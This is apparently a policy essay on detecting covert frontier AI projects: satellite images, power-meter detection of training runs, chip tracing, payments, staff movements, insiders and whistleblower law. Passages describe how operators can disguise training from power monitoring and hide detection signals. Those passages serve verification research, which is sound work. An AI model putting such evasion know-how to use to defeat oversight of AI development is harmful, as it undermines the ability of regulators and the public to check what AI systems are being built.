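Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images are reliable above about 10 MW if nobody is hiding the site. Their conclusion rests largely on one image classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below. Electricity records are also of limited use, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw nearly the same power day and night, just as data centres do. If the owner actively conceals the site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they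 think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

An inspector at a known site could learn more from a power meter. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used this pattern to detect at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them. The best disguise they found escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but a full day of monitoring still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise required 93–267% more computing power to produce an equally good model. All the power data came from simulations, and readings from real data centres may be noisier.

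A meter like this could catch a company that trains a model after promising not to. It's much less useful against a company that trains models openly and does one job for an undisclosed client, because that job looks like the others on the meter. Satellite images have a similar limitation. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even after a perfect analysis of a site, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it".

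### Chips, money and people

Records of chip sales account for more of the world's computing power than satellite images do. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it was looking only for large sites. It had traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. If those were H100s, a sponsor would need only about 3% of them to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. The missing chips are therefore enough to train a frontier model, but they probably have many owners, and some will have been smuggled.

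The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic about tracing chips. Its *Plan A* imagines a deal between the United States and China to locate and monitor AI chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a project contributor, reports that the two governments could track down about 98.5% of existing chips. Under *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the group's own estimate that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. That share of 20.2 million chips is roughly 20,000 to 280,000.

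The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that the American government carries out its side competently. The group says its members had different intuitions and that substantial uncertainty remains. Even so, 20,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in about five months, so a programme that found nearly every chip could still miss a frontier training run.

Big projects also leave a trail of payments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that intelligence agencies look for purchases of chips and other data centre components. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say auditors could also check whether a company's spending makes sense. For example, an AI company that says it used $1 billion worth of computing power for weather simulations would deserve a closer look. A ministry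 that pays through its ordinary budget, or a company that spends its own profits, is harder to detect this way.

Staff movements can also reveal a project. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so an intelligence agency could notice if dozens of them left their jobs for no clear reason. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A halt in publishing is a weaker clue in AI, because companies routinely keep their best methods secret. Tracking thousands of researchers would also seriously invade their privacy, when most of them have done nothing more than change jobs.

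Intelligence agencies can combine all of this with spies and intercepted messages. The nuclear record suggests that these agencies matter a great deal. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recounts that basic safeguards, designed to check declared nuclear sites, missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. International inspectors had no comprehensive way to search for undeclared sites and relied heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies. AI auditors would be in much the same position if a developer hid one project and showed them perfect records of all the others.

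Scher expects covert AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because only chips and data centres leave much physical trace. An agency that finds a project may keep the sponsor's name secret to protect its source.

### Combining the signals

A project that escapes one kind of detection may not escape another. Suppose, as an invented example, that each signal has the following chance of exposing a large covert project in a given year:

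| Signal | Chance of exposure in a year |
|---|---|
| Chip purchases | 20% |
| Power and cooling | 15% |
| Satellite images | 25% |
| Staff movements | 5% |
| Payments | 10% |
| Foreign intelligence | 20% |
| Insiders | 15% |

If the signals are independent, the project stays secret only when none of the seven exposes it. The chance of exposure in one year is then 1 − (0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85), or about 70%, and over three years it rises to 97%.

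But a sponsor that hides one signal well tends to hide the others well too. If half of sponsors are so careful that no signal ever exposes them, and each signal is twice as likely to expose the other half as it is in the table, the average chance for each signal stays the same. The chance of exposure in the first year, however, falls to 47%. After three years it is only 50%, because by then nearly all the careless sponsors have been exposed and only the careful ones remain. In the worst case, the other six signals expose only projects that satellite images would have exposed anyway, and the chance of exposure in the first year is 25%.

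A sponsor can make several signals useless at once by renting space in a large commercial data centre, where the chips, power use and cooling towers have an innocent explanation. But hiding one signal sometimes strengthens another. Baker and colleagues give the example of a data centre built underwater to avoid satellites. Few companies have experience building these, and hiring one would create new potential informants. The true figure could therefore be above or below 70%, and there are no good public numbers to show which.

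### Two secret programmes

During the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the US Army hid the purpose of the work even where the project itself was obvious. People who think a huge project could stay secret often mention this example. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how Los Alamos, the project's laboratory in New Mexico, appeared on no maps and gave its scientists cover stories. But the project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and nobody in eastern Tennessee could overlook Oak Ridge, a new town of some 75,000, or the Army's involvement there. Many workers there watched dials for years without knowing that they were enriching uranium.

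Harry Truman investigated war spending as a senator, but he learned what the Manhattan Project was for only when he became president in 1945. Stalin knew earlier, from spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a closer parallel to a hidden sponsor. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines. It did make some, so a satellite image of one of its plants would have shown a plausible drug factory. The weapons work and the Defence Ministry's role in it were secret.

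In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether to believe them. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and described Biopreparat, a secret Soviet biological weapons programme in which he had run an institute. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, almost 20 years after it had begun.

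Neither case closely matches AI. Both governments could censor newspapers and imprison people who talked, while a private sponsor has to rely mostly on contracts and money and can't expect to hide a new town. In other ways, AI is easier to hide. A bomb programme needs uranium or plutonium, and an anthrax accident kills people, but a trained model is a file that somebody can copy onto a few drives. The chips used to train it are also ordinary commercial products, so they reveal less about their purpose than a uranium plant does.

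### Small and internal projects

Most of the methods above look for big data centres, but many projects that could interest a hidden sponsor don't need one. The imagined software firm would need only one chip and less than two hours to fine-tune an open model to flatter a ministry. No satellite or electricity record would show that. Serious research can also be small. Scher cites an analysis which found that the developers of two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, worked out about half of the models' new methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scales, so a secret project will eventually need more chips to compete with the leading companies.

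A large company can also hide a model inside a publicly known data centre. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. They expect the most capable systems to be deployed internally first, and perhaps never released. Training such a system may take as much electricity as training a public model, but a company that sells AI has an obvious explanation for using it.

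The law may cover some AI systems that are used only internally. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European laws and proposals, and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release. A regulator could use that reading to ask about internal models, but it would first have to suspect that they existed.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers whether a company could secretly use AI to make its own AI much better within months. It lists several objections, including that the company might need customers' conversations to train its models, that foreign spies would probably find out, and that employees are more likely to leak a secret as it becomes more important and more people know it. The first objection is weak if the company can sell an older model and learn from those conversations. The other two seem stronger,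 but they are about whether the breakthrough would stay secret. Even if it leaked, the company could still hide the name of an outside sponsor.

### Insiders and the law

Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. These counts leave out most of the people who built the data centres. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a secret in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99^287, or about 94%. If only 12 of them knew who the sponsor was, the chance that at least one would report the name is about 11%. Automation could shrink both groups, although Baker and colleagues expect companies to keep some human leaders and maintenance staff.

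They consider whistleblower programmes easy to set up but not certain to work, because success depends heavily on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. Rewards might help, and Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that rewards offered across borders may look like paying people to betray their own state.

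California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier AI developers who report dangers, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 to the authorities, or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel for reports. These rules don't cover an accountant who notices payments from an unknown consultancy, or a contractor who labels data.

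New York's general whistleblower law is broader. It protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report to a public body what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. From January 2027, it could protect an accountant in New York who reports that a developer left a 12% owner off its statement to the state. European Union whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and extends to contractors and suppliers' staff.

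An NDA is less of an obstacle to going to the authorities than many workers think. A 2016 US law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. The immunity doesn't cover telling a journalist. People on classified contracts have fewer options and generally have to use approved channels, such as an inspector general.

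All these protections require a suspected violation or a serious danger, and secretly sponsoring an AI system often involves neither. Suppose an engineer learns that a billionaire is paying for a model through a shell company. He owns no shares in the developer, and nobody has made a false filing. She may think users ought to know, but she has no violation to report. If she tells a newspaper, her employer can probably fire her and sue her for breaking her NDA.
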